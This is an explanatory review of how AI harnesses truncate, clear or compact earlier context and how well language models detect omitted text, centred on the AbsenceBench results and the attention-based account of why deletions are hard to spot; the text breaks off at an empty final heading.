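# How well language models notice that earlier text has been omitted, truncated or summarised

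## How earlier text disappears and what the model is left with

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by continuing the text they receive, which is often incomplete. An upload tool with a size limit may cut the last forty pages of a contract, or a coding assistant that has worked all night may replace the record of its work with a one-page summary and carry on from there. Both are omissions, meaning that a person or a program has removed text that was there. If the model notices, it might stop and ask for the missing pages. Otherwise, it might go on as though the contract ended on page sixty, or confidently describe a conversation that it no longer has.

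The problem is most pressing for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a file editor or web search. An agent's history grows with every step, so on a long task the software running it eventually has to discard some of it.

### What a model has of a session

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. *Conversation state*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes each request as "independent and stateless". In its example, a knock-knock joke, once the user has answered "Orange", the developer's program has to send the whole exchange again from "knock knock" onwards, and the model reads it from the start. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers, so that the program sends only the newest message, but the earlier text still goes into the model with every request, and OpenAI bills for it each time.

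The harness is the software that assembles the text for each request. It also runs the tools that the model calls, adds their results, and decides what to leave out. A model's context is all the text it receives for one response. Apart from what the model learned in training, which includes nothing about the current session, the context is the model's only information. If a sentence the user wrote an hour ago is missing from the context, the model responds as if the user never wrote it.

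The context window is the most that a context can hold. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI counts the model's output and reasoning towards the limit along with the input. The guide's example, a 2024 version of GPT-4o, has a window of 128,000 tokens. Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, its coding agent, lists several recent Claude models with windows of 1 million tokens. Agents can fill even large windows. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, report that runs average several hundred thousand tokens in some long agent tests, such as one in which the agent rebuilds a program from scratch. Harnesses often cut text well before the window is full, partly to save money and partly because, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the quality of responses falls as a conversation grows.

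### Four ways of removing text

The simplest method is truncation, which cuts any document over a fixed size down to that size and puts nothing in place of the rest. Claude Code keeps a file of notes from earlier sessions and loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. When it reloads a long "skill", an instruction file for a particular kind of work, in the middle of a session, it keeps only the start, and Anthropic advises users to put their most important instructions near the top. Unless the harness adds a note, the only trace of truncation is whatever looks odd about the ending, such as a numbered list that breaks off or a reference to an appendix that never comes. Claude Code does leave a pointer for some other files. When it reloads recently used files after a summary, it gives only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens, so the model at least knows where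 to find the missing text.

A harness can also drop whole messages from a conversation, and OpenAI offers this as a setting. By default, a request that is too big for the window fails with an error, and nothing is dropped. If the developer chooses "auto" instead, the API (the interface through which programs call the model) discards items until the rest fits. According to OpenAI's *Module*, the reference entry for this setting in its Ruby library, the API drops items from the beginning of the conversation. *Class Response.Truncation*, the entry for the Java library, has an earlier wording in which the API drops them from the middle. The difference matters because people tend to state the task and its conditions at the beginning. Neither entry mentions a marker to show the model where items were dropped.

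The user may also be unaware that the model has lost earlier text. According to a reply in *Conversations API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI keeps every turn of a stored conversation while the model receives only what fits, so a user could scroll up and find an instruction that the model no longer has. In another thread, *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a developer complains that the automatic truncation setting cut anything over about 75,000 tokens down to about 72,000, far below the limits of the models involved. This is a single report and may have another explanation, but if it is right, even developers cannot rely on the documentation to know when truncation starts.

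Clearing old tool results is a more selective method. Agents read many files and search results, and most are of little use a few steps later. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an API feature that, by default, starts clearing once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. It removes the oldest results, keeps those from the three most recent tool uses, and puts a short placeholder where each removed result stood. The model's own calls stay in view by default, so it can still see that it opened a file, but not what the file contained. Salle and colleagues ran a version inside OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, that works backwards through the history after each of the agent's turns. It keeps the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output, and clears the rest only if that would free at least 20,000 tokens. Each cleared result becomes "[Old tool result content cleared]".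 LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, uses "[cleared]" in the example in its *Class ClearToolUsesEdit*.

A placeholder shows the model where text was lost and what kind of loss it was. Experiments have tested whether this makes gaps easier to detect. Anthropic clears the results on its servers just before the prompt reaches the model, and the developer's copy of the history stays complete. The API also returns the number of results and tokens it removed to the developer, while the model gets only the placeholder.

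Compaction goes furthest: it replaces earlier history with a shorter version, usually a summary that the model itself writes. Salle and colleagues put the usual trigger at 90 to 95% of the context window. In UK AISI's *Compaction*, a manual page for the test harness of the British government's AI Security Institute, the default is 90%. Anthropic's API also lets developers request a summary whenever they like. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, a method for training agents to compact well, set out the procedure in symbols. Let I be the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) together with the task instruction, and let a and o stand for the agent's actions and for what came back from each. Before step t the context is

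(I, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁).

When its length reaches a fixed budget, the harness adds a request for a summary, the model writes the summary m, and the harness builds a new context:

(I, m, the last k actions and their results).

Everything between I and the last k steps now exists only as m. At the next compaction the model summarises a context that already includes m, so the second summary is in part a summary of a summary. Other designs keep less. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the summary replaces the entire conversation history, which typically removes 90 to 99% of the tokens.

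The wording of the summary request matters because developers can use it to influence what survives. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Compaction* documentation, which lists a default trigger of 150,000 tokens, includes the full default prompt. In it, Anthropic tells the model that the history "may not be accessible and will be replaced with this summary", and instructs it: "Write down anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The prompt doesn't mention rules or prohibitions. Anthropic also supplies a much longer prompt for developers who run compaction in their own programs, and there it does ask for the user's constraints (conditions on how to do the task, as opposed to what to make) and any promises made to the user.

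The summary that compaction leaves is a weaker sign of missing text than a placeholder, because it need not indicate what it left out. In Anthropic's worked example for that second prompt, one message in the assistant's own voice replaces some fifty exchanges. The message opens with a heading for the task, and the model continues from it "as if it were the original conversation history". OpenAI's version is even harder to inspect. It replaces the pruned history with an encrypted item, sometimes keeping a few earlier items alongside it. OpenAI calls the encrypted item opaque and not meant for human readers, so a user cannot read it to check whether an instruction was kept.

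### The billing folder

In an invented session, an office manager asks an agent to sort a company's shared drive into folders by year and adds, "do not touch the billing folder". The agent opens a 600-line filing guide, lists every file on the drive, and moves the files for 2023, 2024 and 2025 in three batches. The manager then writes, "Now delete the duplicates." The billing folder is full of duplicates because the accountant deliberately keeps a second copy of each invoice.

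Below is what the model's context would contain when it read that last message if the harness had kept everything, and if it had used each of the four methods instead.

| Part of the session | Nothing removed | Truncating the guide | Dropping oldest messages | Clearing tool results | Compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request, with the billing rule | present | present | absent | present | absent |
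| Filing guide, 600 lines | present | lines 1–200 | absent | placeholder | absent |
| List of files | present | present | present | placeholder | absent |
| Three batches of moves | present | present | present | present | absent |
| Summary of the work so far | none | none | none | none | present |
| "Now delete the duplicates" | present | present | present | present | present |

The rule is still in the model's context after the guide is truncated only because the manager typed it into the chat. If she had written it on line 340 of the guide, the model would not have it, because its copy of the guide ends at line 200.

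After the harness drops the oldest messages, the context starts with a list of files that nobody seems to have asked for. The rule is gone, and no remaining sentence refers to it. If the harness dropped items from the middle instead, the first request would remain, but the guide or the list would be lost.

Clearing tool results does the least harm here. The rule is still in the first request. The agent has lost the list of files, but the placeholder marks the loss and the agent can list the drive again.

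Compaction may keep or lose the rule about the billing folder. Suppose the model writes: "The user wants the shared drive sorted into folders by year. Files for 2023 to 2025 are in place. Next, check for leftovers." This summary is accurate and useful, but it omits the rule, so an agent working from it has no reason to leave the invoices alone. Agents' summaries often omit such rules. The design that Jiang and colleagues describe would preserve this one, because the first request is part of I, which stays word for word through every compaction. It would not protect a rule that the manager added later, such as during the 2024 batch. In Claude Code, she could have put the rule in the project's main instruction file, which the harness reloads after compaction. Rules that she attached to particular paths, or put in a subfolder's instruction file, would be summarised with everything else and would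 reload only when the agent next read or edited a matching file.

### What it would mean to notice

"Notice" can refer to several things a model might do about the lost rule, and an experiment on one may be poor evidence about the others.

A model can find an omission by comparison when the original is also in its context. For example, a tester can give it the full filing guide and the 200-line version and ask which lines are missing. Scoring is easy because the tester knows which lines she removed. An agent in the middle of a session rarely has the original, because the harness removed it to keep it out of the context. Still, a model that fails this test would probably do poorly with less information.

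A reader who has only the remaining text must rely on clues in it to suspect an omission. After the oldest messages have gone, the clues are a list without a request and the word "now" in the manager's last message, which implies that something came before. When a harness cuts from the middle of a text, any clue lies where the passage before the cut meets the passage after it, and a clean cut between two paragraphs may leave none. No reader, human or machine, could work out the billing rule from a fluent summary that lacks it. But a careful reader could recognise the text as a summary, consider that the manager may have set conditions that it leaves out, and check with her before deleting anything.

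The manager might also ask, "What did I tell you about the billing folder?" The model could admit the loss by answering that the earlier part of the conversation is no longer available to it. Or it could confabulate, presenting a false account of the past as memory without any intent to deceive, such as "You asked me to sort it by invoice date." Admitting the loss does not require the model to discover a gap, since the question already points to the missing text. The model has to establish that the answer is not in its context, then report that instead of giving a plausible answer. A model could be good at this and still never notice a gap without being asked.

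How to interpret any result also depends on how much warning the model had. Placeholders and messages from the harness are both warnings. If a developer combines Anthropic's clearing with its memory tool, which lets Claude store notes in files, the model automatically receives a notice to save what matters as the threshold approaches. The British institute's harness does much the same by default before it compacts, if such a tool is available. A sensible response to the notice shows only that the model can act on a notice. Even the question "Is anything missing from this text?" is a hint that something may be, and a model that tends to answer yes would score well on it unless the tester included some complete texts.

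Noticing unprompted means pointing out the gap during another task, without a marker or question to prompt it. This would protect the invoices in the versions of the session where the rule is gone. The manager who writes "Now delete the duplicates" gives no warning, because her rule is still on her screen and she doesn't know that the model has lost it.

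## Tests that show the model both versions: omissions against insertions

Finding an omission is easiest when the complete text is there to compare with. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this case by removing about a tenth of a document's lines, giving a language model both versions, and asking it to list what was missing. The prompt identified the complete copy and warned that lines might be gone from the other. Even so, the best of the 14 models tested averaged 71.2 out of 100, and none scored above 40.0 on lists of code changes. Three of the models did far better at finding lines that the researchers had added.

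Newer models do much better on parts of this test. The comparison between missing and added lines also has a weakness, because the added lines came from Harry Potter and the researchers told the models this.

### The task

Each document is a list of elements, which may be lines of verse, numbers or changed lines of code. Fu and colleagues remove 10% of them without marking the gaps. The correct answer is exactly the set of removed elements.

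The benchmark has 4,302 of these pairs. An item averages about 5,000 tokens, including both versions of the document. Current context windows hold many times that, so a low score can't be due to the text not fitting.

The poems come from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. Fu and colleagues cut them to lengths spread evenly between 100 and 1,000 lines, and the average poem has 4,700 tokens.

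The researchers used a program to generate 1,200 number sequences. Each starts between 0 and 9,999, has a step of 1, 4, 7 or 13 between neighbouring values, and runs in ascending, descending or random order. In their example, the original runs 117, 121, 125, 129, 133, 137 and the copy begins 117, 125, 129, 133. A reader could find the missing 121 without the original, because the jump from 117 to 125 breaks the pattern. When the list is in random order, the copy has no such clue.

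The code changes come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and propose edits to it. Each proposed edit, or pull request, comes with a "diff", which marks added lines with a plus sign and deleted lines with a minus sign. Fu and colleagues took diffs with 10 to 200 changed lines from the 20 repositories with the most pull requests. They removed only changed lines that occur once in the diff, so that it is clear which line is missing.

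The prompts frame the task as ordinary help. For a poem, the model is helping a student who is memorising it and "may have missed some lines". For a diff, a developer has edited a project's history and wants to make sure that the same changes will still be merged. Both prompts include a direct question about missing lines, so the test measures how well a model finds omissions when asked, not whether it notices them unprompted. Fu and colleagues describe no items in which the copy is complete, so we also can't tell from their results how often a model would report a gap in an intact text.

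A person could do the task by moving a finger down each copy and stopping wherever the two differ. *No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) explains why this takes so little work. It classifies tasks by how fast the number of small comparisons grows as the text gets longer. When both copies are in the same order, each line has only one plausible match, so a single pass is enough. If the lines of both copies were shuffled, any line might match any other. For a 500-line poem with 50 lines missing, shuffling would raise the number of comparisons from about 500 to up to 225,000. Fu and colleagues also point out that a simple program could solve their whole benchmark in time proportional to its length.

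### How the scoring works

A score for this task has to penalise guessing as well as missed lines. Fu and colleagues check by exact match which lines appear in the model's answer and then calculate an F1 score, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the lines the model named that really were missing. Recall is the share of the missing lines that the model named. F1 is their harmonic mean:

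F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a tester removes 10 lines from a 100-line poem, and the model lists 8 of them as missing, along with 4 lines that are still there. Its precision is 8/12, or 0.67, its recall is 8/10, or 0.80, and its F1 is 0.73.

A model might instead copy out the whole poem as its answer. Its recall would be perfect, because the copy contains all 10 missing lines, but its precision would be only 10/100 and its F1 would be 0.18. This is why Fu and colleagues did not use recall alone, the usual measure in the needle-in-a-haystack test, where a tester hides one odd sentence in a long text and asks the model to retrieve it.

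They use "micro" F1, which is calculated from the total hits, misses and wrong answers across all documents, so a poem with 90 missing lines counts for more than a poem with 10. They report the scores multiplied by 100, and a model's overall average gives the three domains equal weight.

Because the scoring requires an exact match, a model that spots a missing line but changes a word while copying it gets no credit for that line.

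### Scores in 2025

The table shows 10 of the 16 configurations that Fu and colleagues ran. They tested two of the models both with and without a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

| Model | Average | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with chain of thought | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with chain of thought | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
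| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 26.2 |
| o3-mini, with chain of thought | 60.7 | 65.0 | 78.1 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.6 | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with chain of thought | 30.4 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

Scores on poems and numbers vary widely between models. Mixtral, an older open-weight model, scored 4.9 on poems. Copying out the whole poem every time would have scored higher, but Fu and colleagues note that Mixtral gets a perfect score on the needle-in-a-haystack test at the same length.

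The models' scores are close together on code changes. GPT-4o came within a point of Claude 3.7 Sonnet there, though it trailed by almost 28 points on average. Even the top score on code changes was poor, since a model would score 40 by finding four of ten missing lines and wrongly naming six others. When strong and weak models do about equally badly, something besides their ability may be holding the scores down, such as the wording of the prompt or the way the scoring program matches lines of code. Later reruns give some support to this explanation.

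### What made the task harder

Fu and colleagues ran further tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, using a second set of documents in which they randomly varied the share of missing elements between 0 and 50%.

Models scored lower on longer poems. Across the three models, a straight line fitted to length accounted for 55% of the variation in scores on poems, against 19% on number lists and 8% on code changes. The number lists and code changes average only about 1,500 and 1,700 tokens, so they may be too short for length to matter much. Scores on poems fell noticeably within the first 5,000 tokens, whereas Fu and colleagues say that length affects the needle-in-a-haystack test only beyond 100,000 tokens.

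They also found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially on poems and numbers. Their explanation is that when several neighbouring lines are missing, the model can start copying at the gap and carry on, since each line leads to the next. When single lines are missing here and there, it has to stop after each one, skip text that is present in both copies, and find the next gap. If lines are removed at random from a 500-line poem, removing a tenth of them leaves 50 missing lines in about 45 separate gaps, while removing half leaves 250 missing lines in only about 125 gaps.

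The metric may also account for some of the effect. Suppose a reader always finds 80% of the missing lines and misidentifies 5% of the lines that are present. In a 200-line poem with 20 lines missing, the reader finds 16, wrongly names 9, and gets an F1 of 0.71. With 100 lines missing, the reader finds 80, wrongly names 5, and gets 0.86. The score rises, although the reader is no better at the task, because there are fewer present lines to misidentify. The score for copying out the whole poem also rises, from 0.18 when a tenth of the lines are missing to 0.67 when half are. This makes the finding less strange, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much of it is due to scattered gaps.

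Changing the order of the prompt also lowered some scores. In the default version, the user introduces the original and the recitation before giving each one. In the alternative, the two texts come first and the explanation follows. On poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 78.8 to 66.1 and Llama 4 Maverick from 48.7 to 36.6. On numbers, Claude's score hardly changed, while GPT-4.1-mini's dropped from 54.2 to 42.5. On code changes, no model lost as much as a point, and two gained slightly. Fu and colleagues conclude that models find omissions better when the instructions come first. But their alternative prompt still opens with a standing instruction to look for missing lines, and the main change is where the texts are labelled. The drop therefore probably reflects the difficulty of reading two nearly identical poems without yet knowing which is the original.

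The baselines in this comparison are higher than in the main table (GPT-4.1-mini scores 45.4 on poems instead of 30.2), most likely because the comparison used the second set of documents, in which more lines are missing.

Chains of thought raised scores a little but made the output much longer. Fu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 7.9% for the two models tested both with and without them. Gemini rose from 63.6 to 71.2 and Claude from 66.9 to 69.6, an average gain of about 5 points. The models wrote around 8,000 extra tokens per item, roughly three times the length of the average document. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the most, averaging 5.7 times the length of the document. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were rewriting the document in their reasoning to find the gaps. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote a chain of thought but did no better than Llama 3.3 did without one.

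### The comparison with inserted lines

Models might score low on missing lines only because they are bad at comparing two long texts. To check this, Fu and colleagues tested the same three models on poems and code changes, but added lines to the copy instead of removing them. They added lines at the same rate as they had removed them, and asked the models to identify the additions.

| Model | Poems, lines removed | Code changes, lines removed | Poems, lines inserted | Code changes, lines inserted |
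|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 35.7 | 99.5 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 | 31.3 | 99.5 | 92.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 29.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 |

Fu and colleagues describe the difference as an average drop of 56.9%, but this figure is in percentage points, unlike their figure for chains of thought. The six insertion scores average 95.6 and the six omission scores 38.7, a relative drop of about 60%. The difference varies considerably and is only 26 points for Claude on poems.

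They take the result as evidence that missing text is harder for these models to detect than added text. They link this to attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text, and cite an experiment in which placeholders at the gaps raised the scores.

I doubt the control is such strong evidence, because a model could pass it without comparing the two texts. The inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset. The prompt for poems states that the student's extra lines relate to the Harry Potter novels, and the prompt for code changes mentions Harry Potter characters. A line about Hogwarts is easy to pick out in a nineteenth-century poem or a list of code changes. In the omission task, the models had no comparable hint about what the missing lines contained.

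The control's prompts also contain mistakes, but these would make insertions look harder to detect, not easier. The code-change prompt still ends by asking which lines are "missing", although the researchers had added lines. The poem prompt asks "What lines did I miss?" and then requests only the extra ones. The models scored highly despite these mistakes.

*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer version of the test, though not an independent one, since three of the five researchers also worked on AbsenceBench. They wrote 100 inserts for each type of document, using invented legal clauses for contracts, invented code for code changes and invented word problems for collections of school mathematics. The inserts match the typical line length of the surrounding document, and the prompt gives no clue about their content. On code changes, all three main models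 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku) stayed close to a perfect score. On school mathematics, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored about 0.95 with clean text. Tong and colleagues describe the scores for missing lines as far from the ceiling.

Models therefore still notice insertions better than omissions without the Harry Potter hint, at least on code. The size of this advantage is uncertain because some of the new inserts may stand out too. One printed example, a contract clause, names Vantedge Capital in an agreement between two other firms, and a model could notice that the name doesn't belong. The mathematics documents are a better test because each contains 80 unrelated problems, so one more would hardly look out of place. Even there, the printed example is a question with no worked answer, while the real problems all have one. Experiments on models' own reasoning use inserted steps that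 fit the topic.

A stricter control would reuse the same two texts but show the model the shortened poem first and the full poem second, and ask which lines the student had added. The correct answer would be the same list of lines as in the omission task, so only the order of the texts and the wording of the question could cause a difference in score. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Tong and colleagues report this comparison.

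### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Fu and colleagues did not calculate error bars or run significance tests, because repeated runs would have cost too much. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 57 points across three models and two kinds of text, but it could easily explain smaller differences in the main table, such as the 0.6-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on code changes, or the 0.8 points Claude lost on poems when it used a chain of thought.

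The tests used only two prompt wordings and gave the models no worked examples, so better prompting might have raised the scores. They also covered only three kinds of text at moderate length, though the researchers expect other settings to be harder.

The broadest limitation that AbsenceBench acknowledges is its narrow definition of an omission. It covers whole lines removed from an otherwise identical copy, but not a missing step in an argument or missing evidence for a claim. The paper also notes that real users seldom provide both versions, so the scores may overestimate how well models cope in practice. It cautions that a model that solved the benchmark would still not have shown that it handles omissions well.

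Agents do have both the original text and the shortened version just after the model writes a compaction summary. A harness could then ask the model what the summary leaves out. This would be harder than AbsenceBench, because a summary rewords everything and may rearrange it, so the model couldn't compare the two versions line by line or match exact wording.

### Later runs of the same task

The version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Absence Bench* (2025), keeps the headline score of 69.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Other researchers have since rerun or adapted the benchmark, with mixed results.

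*Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing machine-learning tests so that others can reproduce them, includes the most direct rerun of AbsenceBench. The rerun tests Claude 4 Sonnet on all three domains and compares two reconstructions of the test program, one made directly from the AbsenceBench paper and the other from a description of the paper in the new format.

Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 on poems with both programs and 100 on numbers. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a chain of thought, had scored 72.7 and 96.0. On code changes, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 44.7 with the program built directly from the paper and 23.4 with the other. Because the model and documents were the same, the 21-point difference must come mostly from choices in the software, such as how it phrases the question or reads the answer. This difference is larger than the gap between the best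 and the median model on code changes in 2025.

The same rerun gives a rough idea of the statistical uncertainty, which Fu and colleagues did not report. Its intervals are very narrow for poems and extend about 2 to 3 points either side of the score for code changes. Differences of a point or two between models on code changes therefore mean little, whichever program is right.

With the program built directly from the paper, Claude 4 Sonnet averages about 81 over the three domains, ten points above the best model of 2025. Nearly all the remaining errors are on code changes. This result comes from a single reconstruction, not a run of the original software, but the two programs agree so closely on poems that the improvement there looks real.

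Tong and colleagues used newer models and different documents. They were mainly interested in damaged text, such as a scanned page where stray spaces break words apart, so they inserted spaces inside words at eleven rates, from none to one between every pair of letters. They took 100 documents of each type and removed a tenth of the lines. GPT-5.2 scored highest in most settings, while Qwen3-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 did poorly. They plotted the scores for missing lines as curves, so they are hard to compare with the 2025 numbers.

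Tong and colleagues found that adding a few stray spaces to code changes made GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku better at finding missing lines. When they inserted spaces only after the first character of a word, scores on code kept rising as the number of spaces grew. They think the spaces help by breaking up long names such as getUserByEmailAndPassword, which are hard for a model to process whole. If so, part of the difficulty with code comes from its density and has little to do with omission. Density can't be the whole explanation, because the same models found inserted code almost perfectly.

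They also looked again at chains of thought, using contracts. GPT-5.2 improved at every level of damage when it reasoned first, but Gemini 3.0 Flash mostly didn't, and sometimes got worse. In another test with Gemini and contracts, adding three worked examples to the prompt brought no significant gain in most conditions. Those examples consisted of damaged text, so the test only partly answers the question Fu and colleagues left open about better prompting.

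Singhal and colleagues built a version of AbsenceBench from Project Gutenberg passages and trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 20,000 examples of it. They did the same for 21 other tasks. On the 12 tasks that need only a fixed number of passes through the text, including the AbsenceBench one, the average score fell from 0.91 at 2,000 tokens to 0.79 at 32,000. On the other 10, where the number of comparisons grows faster with length, the average fell from 0.85 to 0.51. That harder group includes a shuffled form of the missing-text task, in which the model must find passages that occur in only one of two jumbled collections. These averages cover many tasks, so they are weak evidence about missing text in particular, but they suggest that AbsenceBench is easier than comparing two texts that arrange their material differently, because its texts keep the same order.

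I found no published scores for the leading models of autumn 2026 on the original benchmark, *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*. The project's own leaderboard still lists 14 models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash first at 71.2.

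## Why missing text is hard for attention to find

Fu and colleagues think that models overlook deleted lines because attention works by matching, and a deleted line leaves nothing to match. As evidence, they report that scores rose when they put a marker at each gap.

This is a plausible account of why the task is difficult, but it doesn't follow that attention-based models can't detect omissions. One ordinary model has learned to detect some of them without seeing the original or a marker. When the original is gone, there is a firmer limit that applies with or without attention. If the remaining text is exactly what a complete text would have been, no reader can tell that anything is missing.

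### How attention works

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head calculates a weighted sum of information from that token and the ones before it. In the notation of Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, slightly rearranged, the output of a head at token t is

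yₜ = Σ aₜᵢ W_V xᵢ, summed over all i ≤ t,

and the weights are

aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ · kᵢ) / Σ exp(qₜ · kⱼ), summed over all j ≤ t,

where qₜ = W_Q xₜ and kᵢ = W_K xᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i at that layer, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are tables of numbers learned in training. The query q comes from the token the head is working on, and the keys k come from the tokens it might draw on. The product of a query and a key scores how well they match. The fraction is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Token i contributes its value, W_V xᵢ, in proportion to its weight.

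Suppose the query at one token scores 2 against one earlier token and 0 against five others. Since exp(2) is about 7.4 and exp(0) is 1, the matching token gets a weight of 7.4/12.4, or about 0.60, and the others get about 0.08 each. If someone deletes the matching token, the other five get 0.20 each. The weights still add up to 1, and the calculation has no term for the deleted token.

Fu and colleagues hypothesise that attention has trouble finding missing text because there is "no position to attend to" that corresponds to it. They sound more certain in their abstract, where they call this a fundamental limitation, than in their discussion, where they call it an initial hypothesis and "at least one aspect" of the problem.

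The order of the texts probably makes the task harder still. The model reads the complete poem before the shortened copy, and each token can draw only on the text up to that point. When the model processes a line added to the copy, it can search the original for a match and find none. A line missing from the copy appears only in the original, which the model processed before it read any of the copy, so no later token would produce a failed search. If this reasoning is right, models should do much better when the shortened copy comes first.

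### The placeholder experiment

To test their hypothesis, Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever they had removed a line, so the model would have text to attend to at the gap. They tried two markers, the words "missing line" in angle brackets and a row of ten underscores. The table gives the average F1 over poems, numbers and code changes.

| Model | No marker | Ten underscores | "missing line" |
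|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

The paper reports an average gain of 41.9% for the "missing line" marker alone and 35.7% across both markers, each relative to the score without a marker. In points, "missing line" added 16.4 for Claude, 16.6 for GPT-4.1-mini and 21.9 for Llama. That raised Llama to roughly the level of o3-mini, which wrote about 9,100 extra tokens of reasoning per item to reach that score.

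Claude gained most on code changes, rising from 35.7 to 64.9. The other two models both scored 46.8 on code changes with the words and 36.5 with the underscores. Two different models are unlikely to get the same score to the decimal twice, so one row may contain a copying error. If so, one of the averages in the table is wrong too.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check AI-written clinical notes for errors, treats this experiment as confirmation of the attention hypothesis, but the evidence is weaker than that. A marker gives the model a position to attend to, but it also shows that something is missing, and where. The model can then find the line before the marker in the original and copy the line that follows it. Models are good at such lookups, so scores would rise even if attention to gaps were not the problem, for instance if the models had been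 losing their place while comparing two long texts.

The wording of the marker also mattered. Claude scored 2 points higher with words than with underscores, GPT-4.1-mini 5.6 points higher and Llama 7.6 points higher. Underscores fill a position just as well as words do, so the models were probably responding in part to the marker's meaning.

A fairer test would put the same marker between every pair of lines, whether or not a line was missing there. Each possible cut would then have its own position, but the markers would not reveal where lines were missing. Fu and colleagues did not try this, though their texts arguably had such positions already, since every line ends in a line break, which the model also reads.

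Someone looking for omissions can't mark where text is missing, because, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* puts it, "knowing where the gap is would already be the answer". A harness can add a marker when it removes text, because it made the cut itself.

In the clinical study, the researchers checked the errors that model judges had proposed and confirmed 32.2% of the wrong-dose findings, 24.6% of the fabrications and only 6.1% of the omissions. They explain the gap by saying that a judge can quote a wrong dose but has nothing to quote for an omission. The low figure for omissions might also mean that the judges claimed many that weren't there. When the researchers let an automatic search rewrite the judge's prompt, the winning version told the judge to enumerate, so that it checks for each thing that ought to be present instead of asking what is missing.

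### What a model could find at the join

Deleted text leaves no token behind, but the tokens around it remain. In the example from Fu and colleagues, the original list runs 117, 121, 125 and the copy runs 117, 125. When the model processes 125 in the copy, one attention head could find 125 in the original, and a head in a later layer could retrieve the number before it, 121. The number before 125 in the copy is 117, so the mismatch reveals the omission using only tokens that exist. This is an argument about what the attention formula allows, not a finding about any model.

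The same reasoning might explain why missing code is so difficult to notice, because the method depends on finding the neighbouring line in the original. The missing lines are unique, but the lines next to them may occur many times. A closing bracket on its own line might have a dozen matches in the original, while a line of verse usually has one. Inserted code wouldn't cause this problem, since the model can search for the inserted line itself, and models did find inserted code easily.

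Some scores without markers are also too high for a strict inability, such as Claude 4 Sonnet's near-perfect results on poems and numbers.

*AutoIndexer* (Ishida, Luong and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B, an ordinary open-weight transformer, to revise its own drafts as a person would in a text editor. A program damaged good text by removing, adding or replacing tokens, and the model learned to undo the damage. It had two extra components, one to decide when to start or finish an edit and one to choose the place. The researchers tested it on held-out text with one fault in each draft, without showing it the original or marking the fault.

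| 100 drafts of each type | Model made an edit | Edit covered the right span | Exact repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens removed | 43 | 26 | 10 |
| Noise added | 90 | 69 | 53 |
| Tokens replaced with noise | 92 | 66 | 18 |
| Undamaged | 11 | – | – |

The model edited 43 of the drafts with removed tokens and only 11 of the undamaged ones, so it must have had some information about the gaps. Thirteen of the 43 edits were in the wrong place, close to the number of false alarms on undamaged drafts.

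Removals were still much harder to spot than additions, and Ishida and colleagues remark that a lack of tokens is "easy to miss". This is partly because added noise is out of place wherever it lands, as the Harry Potter lines were among the poems. The removals may also have been easier to detect than real ones, because deleting a few tokens often damages a sentence, while a harness that drops whole messages leaves every remaining sentence intact. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to detect some gaps, but not how often a model without this training would detect them.

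### Absence rules

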